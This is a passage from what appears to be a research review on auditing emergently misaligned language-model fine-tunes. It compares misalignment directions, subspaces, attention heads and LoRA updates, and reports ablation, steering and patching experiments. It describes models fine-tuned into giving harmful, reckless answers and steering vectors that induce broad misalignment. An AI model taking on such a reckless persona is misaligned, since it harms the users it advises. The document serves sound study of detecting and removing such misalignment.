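| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

The full rows group the four students by teacher. Profiles of students with the same teacher have a correlation of at least 0.98, while those of students with different teachers have correlations between −0.27 and 0.02. Four cells are too few for a dependable correlation, but the pattern is clear and reflects where the misalignment came from. An auditor who tested only sports summaries would find rates between 19.5% and 26.5% for all four students and might conclude that they had the same problem.

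A finer comparison would be whether the models give harmful answers to the same prompts. If two models each answer 30% of prompts harmfully, those prompts could be all the same or all different. If every prompt were equally likely to elicit harm, two unrelated models with that rate would both answer harmfully on about 9% of prompts by chance.

Askin and colleagues had a judge model rate how much room each prompt leaves for an answer that is both coherent and harmful. A question about a risky investment leaves plenty, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves little. Prompts with more room produced higher rates of misalignment after fine-tuning. Any two misaligned models will therefore tend to fail on these same prompts, much as any two fine-tunes of one base model tend to have a high CKA score. To correct for this, an auditor could compare models only on prompts that leave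 similar room for harm. As with CKA, comparing two training runs on the same data would show how much agreement to expect.

How a model responds to retraining is a poor substitute for such a profile. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models on harmless data, and data from almost any cell brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, whichever task had caused the misalignment. Two models can therefore both recover after the same retraining even if they went wrong in different ways.

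## Comparing what fine-tuning changed in misaligned models

When two fine-tunes misbehave on the same prompts, an auditor has to look inside them to learn whether the cause is the same. No published study seems to have used CKA or RSA to compare two emergently misaligned fine-tunes. The nearest work, *SliceFine* (2025), uses linear CKA to compare a language model's layers before and after ordinary fine-tuning on six standard language tasks. On two tasks that test whether sentences mean the same thing, the final layer's CKA score stayed high even with higher-rank updates. On sentiment and grammar tasks, CKA scores fell as the rank grew, especially in the upper layers. The distance from the base model therefore depends on the task and the size of the update, and two misaligned models could have moved equally far for unrelated reasons.

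Researchers who study misaligned models have mostly compared the changes themselves, as directions, subspaces, weight updates or individual neurons.

### Directions and activation shifts

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) extracts a misalignment direction using a method from a 2025 paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. The fine-tuned model answers a set of prompts, and a judge model scores each answer for misalignment and coherence. At each layer, the direction is the average activation on the coherent misaligned answers minus the average on the aligned ones. Bakman and colleagues then pick the layer that best separates misaligned from aligned answers.

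This version does not pair the answers by prompt, as Haseeb and Tahir's does, so its direction can reflect the topic of the prompts. If a model gives misaligned answers mostly to questions about money, its direction will partly separate questions about money from other questions.

An activation shift is the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's on the same input. Researchers can measure it without a judge to grade the model's responses, and average it over many prompts to get a single vector.

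Either subtraction removes the large components that two fine-tunes inherit, which is why the unrelated fine-tunes in the earlier example had a CKA of 0.992 on their full activations and 0 on their shifts. But a misalignment direction still contains something inherited. Suppose fine-tunes A and B read the same misaligned and aligned responses, and let $b$ be the direction that the base model itself would give on those responses. Each fine-tune's activations are the base model's plus a shift, so

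$$v_A=b+e_A,\qquad v_B=b+e_B$$

where $e_A$ is A's average shift on the misaligned responses minus its average shift on the aligned ones. The base model can probably tell good advice from bad already, so $b$ is not zero, and both directions contain it. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are perpendicular to $b$ and to each other, and each is half as long as $b$, the cosine between $v_A$ and $v_B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+0.5^2}=0.8$$

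The two models changed in unrelated ways, but their directions look similar. Subtracting $b$ from both directions before comparing them would give a cosine of 0.

A different problem arises if fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations of every response. The vector cancels, so $v_A$ equals $b$, and two fine-tunes that add different constant vectors would have directions with a cosine of 1. Real fine-tuning may come fairly close to adding a constant vector. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that the activation differences on the first few tokens of random text are enough to reveal the training domain. A change that appears even on random text can hardly depend much on the input. The misalignment direction, CKA and RSA could all miss most of such a change, but the activation shift would capture it.

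In practice each model usually reads its own answers, so $b$ differs between models as well. Two models that give similar bad advice in similar prose will have a similar $b$ before fine-tuning contributes anything. An auditor can check for this with little compute by having the unmodified base model read both sets of answers and extracting a direction from each. If the cosine between those two directions is as high as the cosine between the fine-tunes' directions, the wording of the answers is enough to explain the fine-tunes' similarity.

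The misalignment direction is not always a good marker of misalignment within a single model either. Li and colleagues made small edits to the eight standard test questions, paraphrasing them or appending random tokens, which changed how harmful the answers were. Across three fine-tunes, the correlation between harmfulness and position along the misalignment direction ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness from the base model's activations was more consistent, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

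### How high a cosine to expect by chance

Two vectors that point in random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along one of them and scale the second vector to length 1, the cosine is one coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$.

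Many of the models in this field have layers with 5,120 units, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.014. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore be unusual for random directions, and 0.8 is 57 standard deviations from zero.

The standard is too easy to meet. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the cosine similarity between random vectors with the same uneven spread has a standard deviation of about one over the square root of the effective dimension, or 0.2 for an effective dimension of 25. Two directions that come from the same base model, the same prompts and similar responses also share much besides harm, which can raise their cosine similarity.

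Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how much difference a better baseline makes, using three published LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme sports advice. After removing a component common to all three, Nadaf scored how closely their activation shifts pointed the same way. The score averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 over 24 layers. Random adapters matched to the real ones had learned nothing but still scored 0.11, about eight times the theoretical chance level of 0.014.

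The real fine-tunes still score well above that baseline, but a measurement of the first training step shows why this may not mean much. Nadaf computed the direction in which one step of training on a dataset would move the weights, and compared it with the direction that makes misaligned answers more probable relative to aligned ones. For insecure code the cosine was 0.0192, several thousand times the 0.0000029 for a random direction. But harmless chat scored higher, at 0.0233.

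To isolate the effect of harmful intent, Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version pushed further toward misaligned answers on 69% of 75 clusters of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% as large as the push the two versions shared. A similarity score can therefore be thousands of times higher than chance and still have almost nothing to do with harm.

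### Advice data and code data

The best-known comparison of misalignment directions is by Soligo and colleagues. Li and colleagues summarize its finding: models misaligned by fine-tuning on different datasets had highly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues took this as evidence that models converge on a similar representation of misalignment.

Li and colleagues tested whether the agreement extends beyond advice by comparing fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at every layer. In one of their datasets, the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset also causes emergent misalignment. They rewrote some of the data as code while keeping its content, as when the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music.

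| Base model | Training data of the two fine-tunes | Average cosine | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
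| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Qwen rows are close to a controlled experiment. The directions for dangerous medical advice and odd musical tastes have a cosine of 0.80, even though the two have little in common except that both are ordinary chat. Keeping the medical content but rewriting it as code lowers the cosine to 0.46. So the format of the data seems to matter more than its subject, although 0.46 is high enough to suggest that content matters too. The chance baseline is little help in interpreting these values. In the last row, the cosine of −0.12 is more than eight standard deviations below zero, but it would be odd to conclude that the two models have opposite kinds of misalignment.

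These results are strong evidence against a single direction that all misaligned models share. They are weaker evidence that the advice and code models became misaligned for different reasons, because two other factors could lower the cosine similarity.

One possible explanation for a low cosine is noise, which pulls the cosine toward 0. Converting the data to code reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, and a direction estimated from fewer misaligned answers is less accurate. An auditor can estimate the effect of noise by splitting one model's answers in half and extracting a direction from each half. If the cosine between those two directions is only 0.6, then a cosine of 0.46 with another model is close to the highest value one could hope for.

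The other is style. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models fine-tuned on insecure code give answers that are more code-like as well as more harmful. The directions found in these models may therefore reflect the difference between code and prose. If two directions share a harmful component of length 1, and each also has an unrelated stylistic component of length 3, their cosine is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, which is low enough that a shared cause could easily go unnoticed. But noise and style cannot explain everything, because the insecure-code direction also failed to repair the medical Olmo model.

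Li and colleagues' own explanation is that fine-tuning affects each model most on prompts that resemble its training data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The average correlation for the base models' answers was only −0.07.

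The figure of −0.73 is a favourable estimate, because it uses the best layer for each model and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out variation between individual prompts. In the advice datasets, the nearest prompts also left the model the most freedom in how to answer, but this was not true of insecure code. The explanation still fits the table well. The medical, financial and sports data lie in similar positions relative to the test prompts, while the code data lies much further away, and models fine-tuned on nearby data should change in similar ways.

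Bakman and colleagues show that the recipe does not automatically produce high cosines. They fine-tuned four small models, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, on data that was appropriate in its own context but taught a habit that was harmful elsewhere. For instance, training on advice to preserve research data led models to recommend that apps keep their users' personal data. Training on sex-based selection in animal breeding led to discrimination between people, and training on accounts of dangerous feats led to unsafe advice. The three directions from each model were nearly perpendicular, although they shared a base model, a question-and-answer format and an extraction method.

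This makes it harder to dismiss the high cosine similarities among advice models as a side effect of the shared base model. But each of these directions came from questions in its own domain, whereas comparisons of emergently misaligned models usually use the same questions for both models. These models were also only narrowly misaligned, giving misaligned answers to the standard test questions at most 2% of the time.

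### Subspaces

Fine-tuning may change activations along several directions at once, and a researcher can then compare subspaces instead of single vectors. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. A common measure of overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2}{k}$$

The overlap between two $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space is 1 if they are identical and averages $k/d$ if they are random. When each subspace is a single direction, the overlap is the square of the cosine between them.

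Nadaf applied this measure to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not yet been misaligned. The model generated a response under a neutral instruction, then processed that response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences in four domains, including code and sport, and kept the top four directions in each.

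The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average. That is 657 times the random value of 4/5,120, but it means the subspaces were only about half shared. Nadaf repeated the procedure with harmless differences in style, such as formal against casual. Those subspaces overlapped even more than the ones for recklessness, at 0.801, or about 1,025 times the random value.

Comparing the reckless-speaker subspaces with those for style and topic was more useful. The part of the reckless-speaker subspaces shared across domains overlapped by 0.182 with the corresponding part for style and by 0.097 with that for topic. Most of what the domains share is therefore neither style nor topic, at least as Nadaf measured them. But 0.182 is more than a hundred times the random value, so the shared part is not independent of style.

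In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared insecure code with toxic chat, using the same two models for both datasets, the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the version its developers trained to follow instructions. For each dataset, Giordani subtracted the pretrained model's final-layer activations from the instruction-trained model's and found the three largest components of the difference. The largest component for toxic chat closely matched the second-largest for insecure code. Comparing only the largest components would have missed this match, which is a good reason to compare all pairs or whole subspaces.

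The match describes the effect of instruction training on two kinds of text and is not a comparison of two misaligned models. It is relevant to emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on toxic chat would both undo that training.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each fine-tune shifts a model's activations in the same directions on test prompts as on training prompts. They found the principal components of the shifts on training prompts, then used them to reconstruct the shift on each test prompt. With 128 components, the cosine between the true and reconstructed shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token of the prompt. A random 128-dimensional subspace would give about 0.16 in a layer with 5,120 units.

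Some agreement between shifts is expected. Bakman and colleagues explain it with a single linear layer, where a weight change $\Delta W$ shifts the output for input $h$ by $h\,\Delta W$, so similar inputs get similar shifts. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in full models. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning had shifts that were easier to reconstruct. At layer 32 of 64, a curve fitted to this overlap explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for a curve fitted to overlap with random vectors. At the last layer, the first curve explained only 26%.

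The same method would work on two fine-tunes. An auditor could try to reconstruct the financial model's shifts from the components of the medical model's shifts on the same prompts. They could then repeat this with components from a harmless fine-tune to see how much of the agreement is related to harm.

### Weights, neurons and features

Researchers can compare two models' weight updates without relying on a probe set. In LoRA, each update is a product $BA$. The columns of $B$ span the directions in which the update can move a layer's output, and the rows of $A$ span the inputs to which it responds. Many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ have the same product, so researchers should not compare these matrices separately, entry by entry. They can take the cosine between the full updates or measure the overlap between the subspaces. The title of a 2025 paper by Arturi and colleagues, *Shared parameter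 subspaces and cross-task linearity in emergently misaligned behavior*, gives its main finding. Li and colleagues list the paper among the attempts to explain emergent misalignment from a model's internals.

In the usual set-up, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros. Two fine-tunes with the same random seed therefore start with the same $A$, and their updates may respond to similar inputs for that reason alone. Using different seeds controls for this.

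Comparing weights and comparing activations can also lead to different conclusions about the same change. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional subspace of weight space from the updates of the three published advice fine-tunes, and found that fine-tuning concentrated its changes there about a hundredfold. But only 0.3% of the total weight change corresponded to the reckless-speaker subspace. An auditor therefore can't infer high overlap in one of these spaces from high overlap in the other.

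Individual neurons are a natural unit for comparing fine-tunes of one base model, since their numbering already corresponds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare every neuron in a fine-tune with its counterpart in the base model, for models with emergent misalignment, hidden triggers or traits picked up from another model's outputs. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. They can therefore describe a neuron by the text that makes it fire and by what it contributes to the output, without training any extra tool. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, and that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Their method identifies what changed in one fine-tune, so an auditor comparing two would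 still have to check whether the same neurons changed in the same way.

Sparse autoencoders allow a similar comparison with learned features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and finds several "misaligned persona" features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* ranks about two million features by how much their activation changed after training on bad advice, and studies the thousand whose activation fell most. A comparison based only on features that became more active would miss these.

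The list of features came from the pretrained GPT-4o, so the tool describes every change in terms of features the model had before this fine-tuning. It is well suited to showing that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened existing features, but it might miss new ones.

### Three explanations of a high cosine

Suppose the directions for the medical and financial fine-tunes have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Harmful training may have created the same new cause of misbehaviour in both models. The directions may instead reflect a style or format that the two models' answers share. Or the base model may already have had a disposition toward reckless behaviour, which both datasets strengthened. Each explanation would lead to a different pattern of results when the auditor compares one of the fine-tunes with additional models.

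| Comparison | New harmful cause | Shared style or format | Disposition in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a harmless fine-tune in the same format | Low cosine | High cosine | Low cosine |
| With a fine-tune on the same harmful content in another format | High cosine | Low cosine | High cosine |
| With the base model reading the same responses | Low cosine | High cosine | High cosine |

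A harmless fine-tune gives few misaligned answers from which to extract a direction, so for the first row an auditor would compare activation shifts or have both models read a fixed set of responses. Random adapters are a poor substitute because they haven't learned a topic or a format. A harmless control can greatly change how behavioural results are interpreted. Nadaf trained one model on a mixture of harmful data from four domains and another on a matched harmless mixture. The harmful mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 and the harmless one raised it by 115.2, but the first model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the second 1.0%. Without the harmless control, anyone looking at the log-probabilities would have attributed nearly all of the increase to the harmful data.

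For the second row, the best evidence is the cosine similarity of 0.46 between medical advice and the same advice written as code. Neither harmful content nor format can fully explain this value, because content alone would make it higher and format alone would make it lower. Bakman and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions even though all their data had the same format, which also counts against the idea that a shared format is enough to produce similar directions.

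The third row has the most support, though much of it is indirect. Nadaf found the reckless-speaker subspace before any harmful fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of pretrained and misaligned models question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.30 on their two larger question sets. They could also use activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterward. Much is therefore settled before fine-tuning, but not everything, since different harmful datasets produce different scores. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose a possible mechanism in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. They trace emergent misalignment to how a model packs overlapping features into the same space.

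Giordani interprets the change as a loss of earlier safety training. Along the line from the pretrained model's activations to the instruction-trained model's, the insecure-code fine-tune stayed close to the instruction-trained model in early layers and drifted back toward the pretrained one in deeper layers. A fine-tune on secure code would show whether any further training has this effect. Giordani's account overlaps somewhat with Nadaf's, because the reckless-speaker subspace has an average cosine of 0.565 with the direction associated with the model's normal role as an assistant. Becoming reckless and ceasing to act as an assistant may be partly the same change.

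The strongest evidence against a general disposition comes from Li and colleagues. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with their base models instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models were less harmful on prompts further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75, compared with −0.08 under the evil instruction. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. However, the correlations under the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and Olmo's was almost the same under fine-tuning and the evil instruction. The decline in harmfulness is also compatible with a general disposition if fine-tuning strengthens an existing one mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Two fine-tuned models could then have very similar directions but be dangerous on different prompts.

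## Interventions that test for a shared cause

Two fine-tunes can have similar directions but be dangerous on different prompts, so a high cosine does not show that the direction causes the harmful answers in either model. To test for a cause, researchers change one part of a model's computation while it runs and check whether its answers change. To test for a shared cause, an auditor can change one fine-tune's computation using something taken from another, such as a direction.

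### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation of a direction removes whatever part of the activations lies along it. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, each activation vector $h$ becomes

$$h'=h-(h^\top\hat v)\,\hat v$$

If removing a direction from a model's activations makes misaligned answers rarer, the model was relying on something along that direction. Steering instead adds the direction $\hat v$ to an activation $h$ with some strength $\alpha$, giving $h'=h+\alpha\hat v$. It tests whether the direction is enough to produce misaligned answers. Activation patching replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the output of the same component in another model reading the same text. If the behaviour persists, the other model's component can substitute for the original.

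A cosine gives only a prediction of these experiments' results. Suppose the harmful part of model B's activations lies along $v_B$, and an auditor ablates model A's direction $v_A$ from those activations. If the cosine between $v_A$ and $v_B$ is $c$, the harmful part keeps $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length. At a cosine of 0.8, 60% of the length is left, so even a close geometric match would give an incomplete repair. The prediction assumes that B's later layers use the harmful part and don't use anything else that lies along $v_A$, and only the experiment can check that assumption.

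All three methods need a control, because a large enough disturbance can lower the rate of misaligned answers just by making answers incoherent, and incoherent answers do not count as misaligned. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with random directions or random components of the same size.

### Tracing three fine-tunes to the same heads

Haseeb and Tahir applied patching to their medical and financial fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and to their third fine-tune, which was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. They gave all three models the same 69 prompts, each paired with the same two responses from the medical model, one aligned and one misaligned. They used 50 prompts to find the heads, 10 to check choices along the way, and 9 for the final tests.

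They first chose a layer at which to measure misalignment. At each of the 36 layers, they calculated how much closer the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of a prompt were to its misalignment direction than the base model's were. This gap was largest at layer 23 for the medical and financial models, and at that layer it was only 0.0001 below the largest for the sports model. Steering at layer 23 raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 out of 20 in the financial model and from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model. The direction therefore had some effect on behaviour in each model, although these samples are small.

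There are 16 heads in each of the 23 earlier layers, or 368 in all. For each head $H$, Haseeb and Tahir copied its output from the fine-tune into the base model at every token of the prompt and let the rest of the base model run as usual. The head's score is the average change in cosine with the misalignment direction $\hat v$ at layer 23:

$$R(H)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left[\cos\left(h_i^{\text{base}\leftarrow H},\hat v\right)-\cos\left(h_i^{\text{base}},\hat v\right)\right]$$

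A head whose output is the same in both models scores zero, however important it is. The table lists the five highest-scoring heads in each model, where 21.4 means head 4 in layer 21.

| Fine-tune | Five highest-scoring heads |
|---|---|
| Medical | 21.4, 21.1, 20.8, 17.3, 18.3 |
| Financial | 21.1, 21.4, 19.13, 18.3, 22.3 |
| Sports | 21.1, 21.4, 18.3, 18.0, 21.3 |

Heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 appear in every row. Three random selections of five heads from the 368 would have about 0.001 heads in common on average ($5^3/368^2$). All the selected heads come from layers 17 to 22, but random selections from only the 96 heads in those layers would still have just 0.014 in common on average. The full rankings also agree moderately, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.60.

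Chance cannot explain this overlap, but the set-up might explain some of it. All three directions were computed from the same responses, so each contains the direction that the base model would give on those responses. A head that pushes activations toward this shared part would score well in every model. The three runs also used the same training seed, which may have given their LoRA updates the same starting values. Some heads may also change easily under any training on advice. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a fourth model on harmless medical advice, which could have shown how many of the heads recur without harmful data, but they did not report its head ranking.

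### Returning the heads to their base activity

The ranking concerns a direction, so Haseeb and Tahir next tested whether the heads also affect behaviour. As each fine-tuned model generated its answers, they replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with the base model's outputs on the same text. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the selected set. Every model answered the nine test prompts 16 times under each condition.

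| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) | Selected minus random, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |

In each model, the selected set led to fewer misaligned answers than any of the ten random sets. The number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models, so confusion does not explain the drop.

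The effect is much weaker in the medical model, where random heads account for about a third of the reduction. The earlier patching results on the ten validation prompts show the same difference. Copying the five heads into the base model closed about 22% of the gap at layer 23 for the medical model, compared with 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. Most of the medical model's misalignment seems to depend on something other than these heads, even though it shares its top heads with the other two models.

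Each replaced set also includes two heads that are not common to all three models, so the experiment does not show how much of the reduction comes from the shared heads.

### Moving heads between models

Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads by moving their outputs between fine-tunes. They did not let the models write answers in this test. Instead they measured each model's preference $S$, the average log-probability per token of the misaligned response minus that of the aligned one. The share of the target's own head effect that a donor restores is

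$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S_{\text{donor heads}}-S_{\text{base heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}}-S_{\text{base heads}}}$$

On a test prompt labelled SCI08, the financial model's preference is 0.22 with its own heads and −0.04 with the base model's. With the medical model's heads it is 0.08. The recovery is

$$\frac{0.08-(-0.04)}{0.22-(-0.04)}=\frac{0.12}{0.26}\approx 0.46$$

so the medical heads do a little under half of what the financial model's own heads do. Averaged over prompts, recovery ranges from 0.59 for medical heads in the financial model to 1.19 for sports heads in the medical model. The first of these is the only pair whose 95% interval, 0.42 to 0.81, excludes 1.

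Recovery can be positive even when both models' heads discourage the misaligned response. On a prompt labelled RDX10, for example, the medical model's preference for the misaligned response is 0.15 with the base model's heads and 0.12 with its own. The financial model's heads lower it further, to 0.08, which gives a recovery of about 2.3.

The averages hide another pattern, which appears when we subtract the preference with base heads from the preference with each donor's heads.

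| Heads taken from | Effect in medical model | Effect in financial model | Effect in sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Financial | 0.058 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Sports | 0.055 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

In the medical model, all three sets of heads have nearly the same effect. The financial heads are twice as effective in the financial model as in the medical one. The effect of a set of heads therefore depends on the rest of the target model as well as on the donor. The medical model may differ from the other two in the layers that process these heads' output.

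One control supports the view that the medical model's five heads carry something harmful. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the activity of the same five heads in the harmless medical fine-tune with the base model's activity, and that fine-tune's preference barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147. Training on medical text alone does not seem to give these heads much influence over the choice between the responses.

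These experiments have considerable limits. The generation and transfer tests use the same nine prompts, and the experiments cover one base model, with one training run per dataset. The medical model wrote all the fixed responses, so the test may be biased towards its phrasing. All three datasets contain bad advice, which is the case where misalignment directions already agree best. A head's output also depends on its model's earlier layers, so a transplant includes changes from those layers and cannot show which weights caused them.

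### Important components recur across unrelated tasks

Shared components are also less distinctive than they sound. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the components behind six ordinary tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components that contributed most to the answer, according to each of two automated methods. A task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of the examples.

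They then checked whether removing a task's own circuit hurt that task more than removing other tasks' circuits. They tested both whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks, the feed-forward parts of each layer) and individual neurons. Each cell gives the results of the two methods.

| Unit | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit |
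|---|---|---|
| Whole components | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Removing the components found for an unrelated task harms performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own components. With one of two methods for finding circuits, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Neurons are far more specific to a task, but few recur from one example to the next.

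An auditor who finds the same important components in two misaligned models may therefore have found parts that the base model uses for nearly everything. Haseeb and Tahir partly avoid this problem because they ranked heads by what changed between the base model and the fine-tune, which excludes general-purpose heads that training did not change. Replacing the selected heads also changed at most one answer on 30 elementary mathematics questions, which suggests that the heads are not essential to everything, although 30 questions are too few to show much.

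Haseeb and Tahir ranked only the attention heads, although their fine-tuning also changed the MLP blocks. Their search would therefore have missed any cause in the MLP blocks, whether or not the three models share it. That omission could matter, because Li and Subramani found that 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks.

### Using one fine-tune's direction on another

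Soligo and colleagues, whose reports of high cosine similarity prompted much of this work, also used a direction from one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to suppress misalignment in two others. Later experiments with more varied training data have been less successful.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice. Ablating the fine-tuned model's own direction in the most effective group of layers cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. Ablating a direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code did not remove the misalignment.

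The medical Olmo model is the more troubling case because ablating the insecure-code direction more than tripled its rate of misaligned answers. The cosine between the two models' directions was never further from zero than −0.10, so ablation should have left more than 99% of the medical direction's length intact and had little effect on misalignment. The insecure-code direction presumably overlaps with something else that the medical model uses, perhaps something that keeps its answers safe. Li and colleagues did not compare it with a random direction, so this model may also react badly to many kinds of disturbance. Under either explanation, an auditor who reuses the repair on another model risks making that model worse.

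Steering with a direction can produce misalignment in a model that never relied on that direction. Drake and Eberstadt built a second direction without any data on emergent misalignment, using a published method that contrasts a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind. Adding this vector produced broad misalignment in all three models they tried: the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, its instruction-tuned version and a fine-tune on secure code. Ablating it from the medical model did not reduce misalignment. The misalignment rate was 27.3%, compared with 10.1% when they ablated the model's own direction in the same run. This ablation test was weak, because the vector was most effective at the last layer and ablating it everywhere made the answers incoherent.

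The direction from the insecure-code fine-tune had the opposite problem. Drake and Eberstadt moved such directions between models that shared only their pretraining, and got misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But when they added the direction to the instruction-tuned model that the insecure-code fine-tune started from, they got no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. The other vector, at the same strength, produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models work differently, because a direction can fail even in the model that was fine-tuned to produce it.

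### Removing a subspace before, during and after training

Another way to look for a shared cause is to start with the base model, as Nadaf did with the reckless-speaker subspace of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This subspace exists before any harmful fine-tuning, so it cannot be a by-product of a particular harmful dataset.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the subspace out of its activations at every step. The model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and none after fine-tuning without the subspace. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf repeated the experiment after removing the subspace's overlap with the model's normal assistant direction, and the model again gave no misaligned answers.

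Adding the subspace to the original model had the opposite effect. As Nadaf increased the strength, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, well above the fine-tuned model's rate. At least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any strength tested.

Together, the two results are strong evidence that the subspace can carry broad misalignment in this model. It is less clear what the projection removed. A fine-tuned model normally gave the bad advice it was trained to give on about 90% of the relevant questions, but never did so with the subspace removed. The projection may have specifically blocked the spread of misalignment, or it may have left the model unable to play any reckless character. Nadaf could not tell which happened, partly because the same judge score measures both the narrow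 and the broad behaviour.

The timing of the removal matters a great deal. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already been fine-tuned, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% interval, 17% to 52%). The remaining misalignment may depend on other mechanisms that training created, or removal at this stage may be a weaker intervention.

Changing the weights did not work at all. Barring the weight updates from the subspace during training left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for unrestricted updates. Nadaf also tried three edits after training:

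- The first tried to separate the model's general disposition from its ability to portray a bad author on request, and then to remove only the disposition. It damaged the ability at least as much.
- The second subtracted the part of the weight change that corresponds to the subspace. This was too small a part of the change to matter, and misalignment did not fall.
- The third projected the subspace out of the weights that write to the activations. Adding the subspace back made the edited model favour misaligned answers at the same strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay in the region that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

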